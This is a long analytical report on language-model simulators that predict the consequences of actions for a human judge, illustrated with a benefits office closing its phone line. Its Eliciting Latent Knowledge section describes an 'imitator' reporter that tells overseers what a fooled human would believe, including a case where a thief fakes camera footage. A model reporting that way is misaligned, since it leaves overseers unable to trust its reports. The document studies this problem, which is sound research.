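
- Staff will spend less time on calls.
- Claims will arrive in a standard layout, with fewer missing dates.
- People who are comfortable online will apply in the evenings and at weekends.
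- About 15% of the people who now telephone will claim late.
- The office will need new software and two days of staff training.
- The office will record fewer complaints.
- The telephone handsets will get less wear.
- A local newspaper may report the change.

Every item and probability on the list is correct, and the list looks balanced because it includes a harm, the late claims. But it leaves out the 5% of callers who will stop claiming, so the manager works with an expected harm of 1.5 per caller instead of 6.5.

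Two standard measures explain why the manager won't notice:

precision = true items on the list / all items on the list

recall = important consequences on the list / all important consequences

"Important" here means that the consequence matters to the judge. Suppose four consequences matter to the manager: the staff time saved, the better service for people online, the late claims and the lost claims. The list has a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%. The manager can estimate precision by checking the items one at a time. To estimate recall, the manager would need to know about the lost claims already. (A later cut for severity could also remove a harm that the simulator had predicted, but here the simulator never wrote it down.)

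### A tool that reports and a reply about relevance

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting a safer way to use such AI. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable results and other actions that score well. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say such a program wants anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

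This resembles Sun and colleagues' later claim. But reporting consequences is usually harder than it is for Google Maps. Its engineers knew that drivers care about time and distance, so they decided what to report before the program planned any routes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year by asking how anyone would turn "describe the consequences of an action to the user" into mathematics. His own attempt told the program to bring the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences closer to reality. A program following that instruction has to model the user as well as the world and choose among possible explanations. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a complete report can be useless. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full answer to "why?" would be a search tree with billions of sequences of moves.

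Most of his reply concerns other matters, such as the danger of a program that optimises what people believe. For the choice of consequences, the important word is "relevant", and the argument behind it can be set out like this:

1. An action has too many consequences for anyone to report them all.
2. A report helps the judge only if it includes the consequences that matter to the decision.
3. Which consequences matter depends on what the judge cares about.
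4. No program can pick them out reliably without information about what the judge cares about.

So a program that reports consequences usefully needs information about what the judge cares about.

In *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong argued that people couldn't solve the problem by choosing the best of several summaries from the program, because they wouldn't know what the summaries left out. They could train the program on toy problems, but good summaries of small plans don't guarantee good summaries of large ones. He thought spot checks were about the best anyone could do.

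### Does the argument work?

An action has too many consequences to report. The simulator lists five events that follow from each one, so the first four levels of its search contain 780 events. A manager who spent ten seconds on each would need more than two hours. A language model acting as the judge could read all 780 quickly, so the limit on reading matters less than it did in 2012. But those 780 events are already a selection, because the simulator selects which five to list each time. Sun and colleagues expect the simulator to follow whatever is "pertinent to the initial action", but they don't explain how a model with no information about human concerns could identify those events.

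A useful report has to include the consequences that matter, but it can include others too. A simulator could therefore report everything in a broad, easily defined category, as long as the category covers whatever the judge might object to. The judge would then discard the trivial items. Several researchers have tried to define such a category, but it is still an open question whether one exists.

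Alignment researchers call a category value-laden if nobody could apply it reliably without a lot of information about human goals and desires. Their usual example is "important side effect." Suppose a program has to cure cancer without any important side effects. One treatment raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably matters little. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotional state. A doctor would warn the patient only about the serotonin, even though both increases are 5%.

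Predicting further effects would not be enough for the program to choose which ones to list. It would predict that the extra serotonin changes how the patient feels and the extra thyroid hormone doesn't, but also that both substances change countless other things in the body. Feelings are worth reporting rather than enzyme levels because patients care about how they feel, which is not a reason the program could get from chemistry.

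The weakest step is the one from "depends on what the judge cares about" to "the program must have special information". It rests on the fact that a program could know everything about blood chemistry without knowing which changes people mind, because there are endless possible ways of valuing outcomes, and they disagree about which variables matter. But what people mind is also a fact about the world, so a program can learn about it by prediction. A program that can predict what patients complain about, pay to avoid and sue over has learned a great deal about which side effects are important.

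The conclusion also counts only against a simulator that doesn't know human values, not against one that knows them without sharing them.

### People also select by their norms

The definition of a cause needs no values. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, set out the formal version due to Halpern and Pearl. In outline, an event X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

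- X and the outcome both happened;
- with some other facts held as they actually were, changing X would have prevented the outcome;
- no smaller part of X would satisfy these conditions.

Suppose a caller loses a payment after the telephone line closes. The closure was a cause, because the caller would otherwise have telephoned. The caller's lack of an internet connection and a neighbour's refusal to help with the form were also causes. People explaining what happened usually mention only one or two of these.

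Psychologists have found that norms influence which causes people mention. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down a message. Department policy allows assistants to take the pens but not professors. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes a repeat of the experiment in which people rated how much each person had caused the problem. The professor's average was 4.05 and the assistant's was 2.51. The gap was smaller than in the original experiment but still statistically significant. Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that norms have this effect because they influence which alternatives people imagine. On their account, people find it easier to imagine the professor obeying the policy than the assistant giving up something the policy allows.

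Norms also affect how people describe side effects. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts Knobe's best-known experiment, from 2003, in which a businessman starts a programme and says that he only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. People are more likely to say that he caused the effect intentionally when it is harmful, even though his aim is the same in both versions.

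This could affect the manager's list even if it contained no factual errors. Someone who thinks every adult should be able to fill in an online form would probably say the callers lost money because they "failed to apply". That person would then count the loss as something the callers did and leave it out of the consequences of closing the line. A simulator that learned to explain events from people with this attitude might leave it out for the same reason.

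Which causes people name depends on more than norms of duty. In one of the stories that Zhang and colleagues use, an employee notices that a colleague has forgotten to oil a machine and doesn't oil it herself. Oiling it isn't her job, but the answer recorded from human experiments is that she caused the breakdown. Still, people tend to name actions as causes more readily than failures to act, so they might mention the closure but not the office's later failure to contact people who had stopped claiming.

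People in these experiments judge what caused an outcome, whereas a simulator predicts the effects of an action. The experiments are good evidence that everyday talk about causes, which language models learn from, is full of value judgements, but they don't measure how often a list of predicted effects leaves something out.

### Language models on the same stories

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave language models 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from published experiments. They asked 25 people about each story and classed the answers as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4 agreed with the human answer for 43.1% of the causal stories, the highest rate of any model they tested. These models are all long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern of errors is still interesting.

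The researchers estimated how much each feature of a story changed the probability of a "yes" by comparing the average answer when the feature was present with the average when it was absent. People were more likely to call an event the cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual. Two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction.

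An earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, could usually tell which of these features a story contained. After seeing a few examples, it labelled the causal features with 85.5% accuracy. But its own judgements of the causal stories matched people's only 37.8% of the time, little better than guessing among three answers. This is some evidence that a model can recognise what matters to people, such as a broken rule, without giving it the same weight they do, although the researchers never asked the model to predict people's judgements.

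Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at whether training after the first stage introduces Knobe's effect. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each in a base version and a fine-tuned version. In one of the 80 scenarios, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally he caused the deaths, from 0 to 10. Half the scenarios have harmful side effects and half have beneficial ones, so the size of the effect is

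Δ = mean rating for harmful effects − mean rating for beneficial effects

The base models' intentionality ratings for good and bad effects largely overlapped. All three fine-tuned models rated the harmful effects as more intentional, and each showed a statistically significant difference from its base version. When the researchers replaced the activity in one critical layer of a fine-tuned model with the activity from its base version, the model no longer rated harmful effects as more intentional.

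So a simulator that has been through alignment training may describe events with more of a human moral slant than its base version would. That might help the judge if it makes the simulator quicker to notice harm, but not if it makes the simulator quicker to blame the callers. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so some of the overlap in their ratings may be noise. Rating a man's intentions is also a very different task from deciding which effects of a policy to report.

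### Knowing what people mind

A language model has learned from complaints, court judgments, newspaper letters and charity reports, so it can probably predict that people will mind losing a benefit. A designer could therefore tell it to list the events the people affected would most object to, and it could do this without objecting to any of them itself. This is the most convincing answer to the value-laden argument, which shows only that the model needs information about what people value.

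But the text a model learns from covers some people's concerns better than others'. People who read with difficulty write fewer letters and reviews, so most written accounts of their troubles come from journalists or charity workers. The callers most likely to stop claiming may therefore be among those whose concerns the simulator has learned least about, and more text from the same sources wouldn't necessarily help.

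New situations are also a problem. Alignment researchers imagine a program that learns the category "person" from ordinary examples and then encounters the frozen brain of someone who hoped doctors would one day revive them. In most physical respects, the brain resembles a rock more than a living human. Whether to protect it depends on considerations that never came up in the examples. A simulator may face the same difficulty when a new technology makes a new kind of harm possible, because nobody has yet written about objecting to that harm.

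People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some would call vodka a poison and others wouldn't, though they agree about what it does to the liver. A simulator therefore has to predict what particular people mind, rather than what people mind in general. Sun and colleagues' system partly does this by treating each affected group separately, but it can cover only groups that a model has already identified. People who don't know the name of the benefit they need are a harder group to think of than people without internet access.

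### Checklists and pooled simulators

A judge could supply a checklist instead of relying on the simulator to select the important consequences. The manager might ask for the effect on staff time, costs, processing speed, complaints and the number of eligible people who receive money. The simulator could then forecast each effect without ranking them by importance. A checklist also makes some omissions visible, because the judge can see which questions were left unanswered. Someone who had never thought about lost claims could still get a forecast of them by using a checklist from a charity that works with claimants.

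However, a badly chosen question can do harm. Complaints may fall after the line closes because the people with the most to complain about can no longer call. And a checklist can't include a harm that nobody has thought of. Armstrong warns that if the definition of a good summary misses something people value, such as their autonomy, a powerful planner will sacrifice it to score well on everything else. Even when the simulator only forecasts and the office chooses the plan, an office that compares many proposals using the same checklist will tend to choose ones whose harms aren't on it.

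A checklist could end with a question about any other serious harm, but the simulator would again have to decide what counts as one. *Graded Causation and Defaults* describes a similar circularity. In its example of a pen shortage, anyone can check the policy on pens before deciding who caused the shortage. But if the norm were "don't cause problems", nobody could tell who had broken it without first deciding who caused the problem. Likewise, an instruction to list anything that would be a problem doesn't help a simulator that doesn't already know what people consider a problem. Fixed safety rules in the simulator's prompt, like any checklist, cover only the harms they name.

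Another possibility is to run several simulators with different prompts and combine their lists. Suppose there is a probability q that a harm lies in a blind spot they all share, and that otherwise each one misses it independently with probability r. Then the probability that all n of them miss it is

q + (1 − q) · rⁿ

If five simulators share no blind spot and each misses the lost claims half the time, all five will miss them only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared blind spot hides the claims from all of them (q = 0.3), and that otherwise each misses them independently about 29% of the time (r ≈ 0.29). Each simulator still misses the claims about half the time, but all five now miss them about 30% of the time, and adding a hundred more simulators would barely lower that figure.

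Prompting the same model in different ways may leave much of the blind spot in place. Nie and colleagues told models to answer as 25 different characters, such as a liberal activist. On the moral dilemmas, agreement with people ranged from 18.5% for the worst character to 37.1% for the best. On the causal stories, where they used a different version of the model, it ranged only from 37.2% to 42.7%. The characters seem to have changed the models' moral judgments more than their causal judgments. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator used for testing may share omissions with the system it tests. Models from different developers would probably be more independent, although they learn from much of the same text.

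Someone also has to combine the lists. Keeping only the items that appear on most lists would discard a harm that only one simulator predicted, which pooling was meant to catch. Keeping every item would give the manager five versions of the prediction about handsets.

### Trying to measure impact without values

Impact measures are formulas for how much an action changes the world. Researchers designed them to stop a program from causing damage while it pursues another goal, by subtracting a penalty for large changes from its reward. They could also help a simulator choose which consequences to list. If every harm people care about were a large change by some neutral measure, the simulator could list the large changes and leave the judge to evaluate them.

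Counting the affected objects is too crude. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) describes a grid with two paths to a goal. Taking one path kills a person, and taking the other breaks ten vases. When GPT-3.5 scored each object separately, the scores added up to −10 for the path with the person and −30 for the path with the vases, so killing the person scored better. When asked to compare the two paths as wholes, GPT-3.5 preferred the one with the vases. A program trained with the help of these comparisons learned to avoid the person. The correction came from GPT-3.5's knowledge of what people value, which a count of broken objects leaves out.

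Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures lost options instead. It compares the situation s after an action with the situation s′ that would have existed if the program had done nothing:

penalty = (1 / |S|) · Σ max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

The sum runs over every possible situation x, and |S| is the number of situations. R(s, x) measures how easily the program can get from s to x. It is 1 if the program is already in x, smaller if x takes longer to reach, and 0 if x can't be reached. The penalty therefore grows when an action cuts off situations that the program could otherwise still have reached.

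Suppose the only things that can vary in the benefits office are a handset, which is new or worn out, and a caller's claim, which is live or permanently lapsed. That makes four situations, all reachable at the start. If we ignore the time each change takes, R is 1 for every reachable situation. If the handset wears out, the two situations with a new handset become permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If the claim lapses, the two situations with a live claim become permanently unreachable, and the penalty is also 0.5. The formula identifies both changes as irreversible but treats them as equally important. A designer could give more weight to situations in which the claim is live, but that would reintroduce human values.

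Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, measures how an action changes what the program could achieve on a set of other goals. In a simple form,

penalty = (1 / n) · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

where n is the number of goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the program could expect to achieve on goal i after taking action a in situation s. Suppose the goals are processing forms and saving money. Closing the line raises the attainable score from 6 to 9 on forms and from 5 to 7 on money, so the penalty is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The formula reports a substantial impact, but it consists entirely of gains for the office. The lost claims add nothing, because the office can process forms and save money just as well without those callers.

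The designers found that even randomly generated goals made programs behave cautiously in small test worlds. Random goals would help here too, if some of them depended on whether a caller's claim was live. But others would depend on the state of the handsets, and the formula would treat both kinds the same. The measure is also based on what the program can achieve, while the harm to a caller is in what the caller can no longer do.

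Other researchers try to protect people's power instead of the program's. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a proposal by Heitzig and Potham in which the goal combines different people's power in a way that penalizes inequality. Under this proposal, a caller's losing the ability to claim would count as a loss. Concern for people's power and for equality is a human value that the designer has built into the goal.

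The same paper notes that computing reversibility, reachability or power requires a world model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. If the simulator's description of the benefits office had no way to represent a lapsed claim, each of these formulas would score the lost claims as zero.

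## Describing consequences in terms people care about

Suppose the simulator does predict the lost claims. Its output could read "one caller in twenty will lose money they are entitled to" or "claims from this group will fall by 5%". Both sentences accurately describe the same event. But claims also fall when people find work, so a manager who reads only the second may take it as good news.

### From internal variables to a sentence

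A neural network computes with long lists of numbers, which a judge can't assess directly. Write z for the network's internal description of the predicted situation. Something has to turn z into words:

report = g(z, q)

Here q is a question, such as "what will happen to the callers?", and g is the translation. The judge sees only the report, so if g produces the same report for two situations, the judge has to give them the same severity, even if one is much worse.

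The manager gives a severity of 100 to a caller who loses money they are entitled to, and would give 0 to one who stops claiming because they found work. Suppose the manager reads that claims will fall by 5% and thinks the two explanations equally likely. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per caller, when the true figure is 5. The bound on total variation does not limit this error, which comes from g and can arise even when the forecast in z is perfect.

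### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this translation through a thought experiment. An AI system controls a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

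The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

To analyse the reporter, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human observer each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. One possible reporter, which they call the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and gives the matching human answer. Another, which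 they call the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. This report calls the second one the imitator, to avoid confusion with the simulator that lists consequences.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Translator's answer | Imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
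| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the footage and fools the person labelling it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief fakes the footage after training has ended | No | None | No | Yes |

Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people have labelled. If they use only cases where people are sure and right, the translator and the imitator give identical answers, so training favours neither. But if a thief fools the labeller in 10 of 1,000 cases, the translator matches 99% of the labels and the imitator matches all of them, so training favours the imitator.

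The imitator has learned to produce the answers that people gave. It can do this without any intent to deceive, which would be a separate danger.

The same thing could happen at the benefits office, where the manager's "camera" is a screen of statistics. Suppose the new online form times out after twenty minutes and records the visit as abandoned. A model that predicts the statistics well has to represent the time-outs, because they affect the number of completed claims. Staff could train a reporter on earlier closures they had investigated thoroughly, but the translator and the imitator would agree about all of those. Asked about the new form, the translator would answer that slow readers can't finish it, while the imitator would answer that fewer people want the benefit, because the manager would conclude that from the screen.

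### Attempts to rule out the imitator

Better labels help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person tamper with the vault in ways that other people wouldn't notice, and label those cases truthfully. The office could do this by planting flaws in test forms. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would now get some answers wrong. But a reporter that copied an observer who checked for every flaw a person could think of would still score perfectly, and would fail only on tampering beyond that. That might be good enough for an online form, whose flaws people can understand. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about a system that exploits physics nobody understands.

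Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into a theorem. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest, on their definition, if

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the model observes) for every other value ŷ

where the probabilities are the model's own. They suppose that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method treats all models with the best possible score alike, it may produce the imitator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every fully capable model is an imitator.

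The proof makes the tie in the table rigorous, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce an imitator. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals or favor one kind of model over another.

Penalising complexity is one such method. The imitator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the translator might be simpler. But those definitions can get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. For example, defining "a person in the room" takes much longer in terms of atoms than in terms of solid objects. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the imitator becomes simpler than the translator when the predictor is detailed enough.

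In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault example, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. In one proposal, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames. What happens in the room has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator's answers hardly change either, but the imitator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes.

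The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also have to change abruptly. This is a problem for applying the penalty to a model that reasons in text.

The Center rejects a method once it can describe one case where the method would fail. This is a sensible standard for a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often real reporters turn into imitators.

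### Concerns with nothing to refer to

The vault contains a real diamond, which both the predictor and the observer can represent in some way. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers what happens when a person's values depend on something that may exist only in that person's model of the world.

People mostly care about things they infer rather than things they sense. A parent wants a child to be happy, not merely to smile in photographs, and happiness is a variable in the parent's model of the child. In symbols, the judge wants to know

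E[ u(X) ]

where X stands for the variables in the judge's model and u is how much the judge values each combination of them. The simulator predicts its own variables, Z. Someone then has to find which functions of Z, if any, correspond to X. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because the judge's concepts seem to point at things in the world and it may be unclear what those things are.

His extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An accurate model of the world presumably contains no ghosts. If a simulator adopts the person's model, its predictions get worse, and if it keeps its own, nothing in that model corresponds to what the person cares about.

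More ordinary cases are common. The manager may want to protect "genuine claimants" and believe that callers are either honest or idle. An accurate model might contain no such division, because the same caller may apply promptly one year and give up the next. A good human adviser would describe how callers behave and let the manager reconsider. People revise their concepts when they learn more, and someone who stops believing in ghosts can still want to respect the wishes of the dead. When the judge's concept has no counterpart, the simulator therefore has to detect this and describe what is there instead.

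Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because their ratings depend on what they believe about an outcome, and they care about what actually happens. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but not if the pictures leave the killings out. The AI infers that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

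Wentworth doesn't think every concept is in this position. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that pattern.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Cruel", "humiliating" and "coerced" are harder to classify than "tree". Calling an action cruel partly describes what happened and also condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a long dispute about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated.

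If the descriptive part of a word like "rude" can be separated from the evaluation, a simulator could supply the description and leave the evaluation to the judge. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that if something causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, it is rude. A simulator could predict the offence and its cause without using the word "rude". The same seems to be true of "lewd". Someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it, which suggests that the condemnation is added to the facts.

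"Coerced" is harder to define neutrally. The definition "made to do something by the removal of the alternatives" is too broad, because a shop that stops selling tea removes an alternative without coercing anybody into drinking coffee. The definition could also require that the person had no acceptable alternative, or lost one they had a right to, but both conditions depend on value judgments.

John McDowell turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument that an evaluative concept can't be divided into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases. If it could, an outsider could learn which cases the concept covered without understanding the attitude. But an outsider who can't enter into a community's moral outlook, even in imagination, seems unable to predict how its members will apply their words to new cases. Williams, and Hilary Putnam in a 2002 book,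 took the stronger position that description and evaluation are fused in thick concepts. Some philosophers add that no neutral similarity unites the things people call cruel.

Stephan Burton's reply keeps the neutral and evaluative parts of a word's meaning separate without claiming that the neutral part covers exactly the right cases. On his account, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first", and not every instance qualifies. Someone who takes a benefit may not be selfish if it could have gone to two other people, but may be if it could have gone to seven.

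Burton's account may rescue the separation of fact and value in philosophy, but it helps a value-free simulator less than it seems to. A simulator that used only the neutral part of "selfish" would have to report every instance of people putting themselves first and leave the judge to pick out the selfish ones. Whether the neutral part alone picks out the right cases therefore matters more to a designer than whether the two parts can be separated.

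Even if McDowell is right, his argument only requires a model to understand an outlook, not adopt it. An atheist who grew up among believers can predict quite well what they will call blasphemous. A language model has also read what people who use these words have written, including their reasons and their expressions of indignation, so it has more to go on than an outsider who is given only neutral descriptions. Researchers can test its understanding by comparing its answers on new cases with those of people who use the word competently. Thick concepts, like the value-laden argument, are therefore mainly a problem for a simulator that doesn't know human values.

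### Whether good predictors arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if anything that predicts the world well ended up with roughly the concepts people have. The idea that it does is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its supporters think useful high-level concepts reflect patterns in the world rather than quirks of the observer.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one predictor's concept is certain to be translatable. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when it meets two conditions:

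- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), so that once Λ is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other;
- redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Someone can measure it in either of two distant parts of the gas, and once they know it, tracking the molecules in one part tells them nothing more about the molecules in the other.

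The two conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable must also account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Λ appears in both, so Bob's variable must contain it. The conditions are necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. For Λ to be translatable in both cases, it must be possible to determine Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

The amount of money a claimant received from the benefits office nearly meets the conditions. It appears in both the office's payment records and the claimant's bank statements, and once you know the amount, you can learn little about the rest of one document from the rest of the other. Many things people care about are more private. A caller's humiliation at asking a neighbour for help may leave a trace in only one conversation, so the theorem does not guarantee that another predictor's concepts would capture it.

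Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents, their name for variables that meet both conditions, don't always exist. The interesting real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, though the theorem allows for small errors. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that training will find it. A predictor could represent the concept "stolen" perfectly while the reporter attached to it gave the answers a fooled observer would give.

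One argument that concepts converge in practice is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide up the world much as adults do. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues also suggests that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. This is encouraging, but most networks learn from text that people wrote or pictures that people chose to take. Their concepts could resemble human ones because of that shared source, rather than because there is only one workable way to divide up the world. In that case, the resemblance might not extend to new kinds of harm.

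Christiano and colleagues were more doubtful in 2021. They thought it possible that at least some of the reasoning in language models had no short explanation in human terms, and that this would increase as the models improved. Newer mathematical work by Friedl and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the model and its developers share the same set of variables and leaves mismatched concepts for future work. Their impossibility result therefore holds even when the concepts match perfectly, so convergence on the same concepts wouldn't be enough to produce an honest reporter.

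### A simulator that already writes in words

Sun and colleagues' simulator has an advantage over the predictor in the vault because it outputs sentences rather than video, and it uses human vocabulary, including words like "evicted", "entitled" and "ashamed". Nobody has to train a separate reporter to connect its variables with human ones. It also predicts each event from the written chain of earlier events, so a judge can read part of its working description of the world. This removes much of the difficulty about alien concepts, at least for familiar kinds of events.

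It helps less with the imitator. Because a language model learns to predict text, what it writes about closing the telephone line may reflect what its computation implies will happen, or only what people usually write about such closures. Christiano and colleagues raise this doubt about language models. The two agree whenever the usual account is correct. But suppose that most published accounts of closures came from the offices themselves, which described falling claims as a successful move online. A model could learn to write the same thing even if it had also learned, from debt advisers' reports, that many of the missing claimants were in trouble.

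Familiar words also don't guarantee a stable concept behind them, as GPT-4 showed when "cube" and "sphere" replaced "box" and "ball".

Each prediction builds on the earlier descriptions, so their wording can change the forecast as well as the judge's impression of it. After writing "claims from this group will fall by 5%", a model might naturally predict that the office saves money, whereas after "one caller in twenty will lose money they are entitled to", it might predict that some of those callers fall behind with the rent. A bland description early in the chain can therefore leave the arrears out of the forecast.

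A designer can reduce these risks without giving the simulator any values of its own. The designer can ask it to describe the same event in both the office's terms and the claimants' terms, and can ask concrete questions with plainly right or wrong answers. For example, asking how many eligible people will receive less money than before separates those who gave up from those who found work. When the simulator uses a thick word like "humiliating", it can also give the facts behind it, such as that the form makes people tell a neighbour what they earn, so that the judge can accept the facts and still reject the word.

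The designer could test for an imitator by describing two forms that turn away the same number of eligible people, one with a visible error message and one that fails silently. If the simulator predicts lost claims only for the form with the visible error, even though its instructions describe both faults, the manager has good reason to distrust its answers about harms that nobody would notice. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing answers across similar cases in this way, but they warn that a reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent.

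## Estimating how likely each consequence is

A manager who reads that some callers will lose money they are owed also needs to know how many. The manager might keep the telephone line if one caller in twenty would lose money, but close it if only one in two thousand would. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues didn't compare their simulator's likelihood labels with how often such events happen.

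Alignment training can change such estimates for better or worse, separately from its effect on the model's preferences.

### How people act and how they ought to act

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value every round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product.

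Each model read the rules and the history of the game so far. The researchers then compared the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers as the next word:

p(accept) = P("accept") / [ P("accept") + P("reject") ]

The model whose predictions correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly.

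| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Simple two-player games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-player games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, but aligned models did better on games played once and on lotteries. Even in multi-round bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32 at predicting the first round, then lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

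Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what alignment training rewards. Human raters prefer answers that are fair, cooperative and polite, so the model learns to predict behaviour that people would approve of. In a single simple choice, people stay fairly close to the textbook answer, but after several rounds with the same opponent they bluff, retaliate and bear grudges.

The mathematics of preference training makes this plausible. In the standard theory, the ideal result of the training is

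P_aligned(x) ∝ P_base(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and β again limits the model's drift from its starting point. Suppose a base model predicts that 60% of people will accept a mean offer politely and 40% will reject it angrily. If the reward for the polite answer is higher by exactly β, training multiplies its weight by about 2.72. The prediction becomes 80% polite and 20% angry, so the chance of an angry rejection has halved although nothing about people has changed.

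Asking for a prediction instead of advice did not remove the problem in bargaining and negotiation. Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, and the base models still beat the aligned models 105 to 3. Asking the models to play a selfish person also made little difference. The aligned models did not lose on the lotteries, so the gap isn't a sign of general damage. The researchers conclude that the training changes which behaviour a model expects and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

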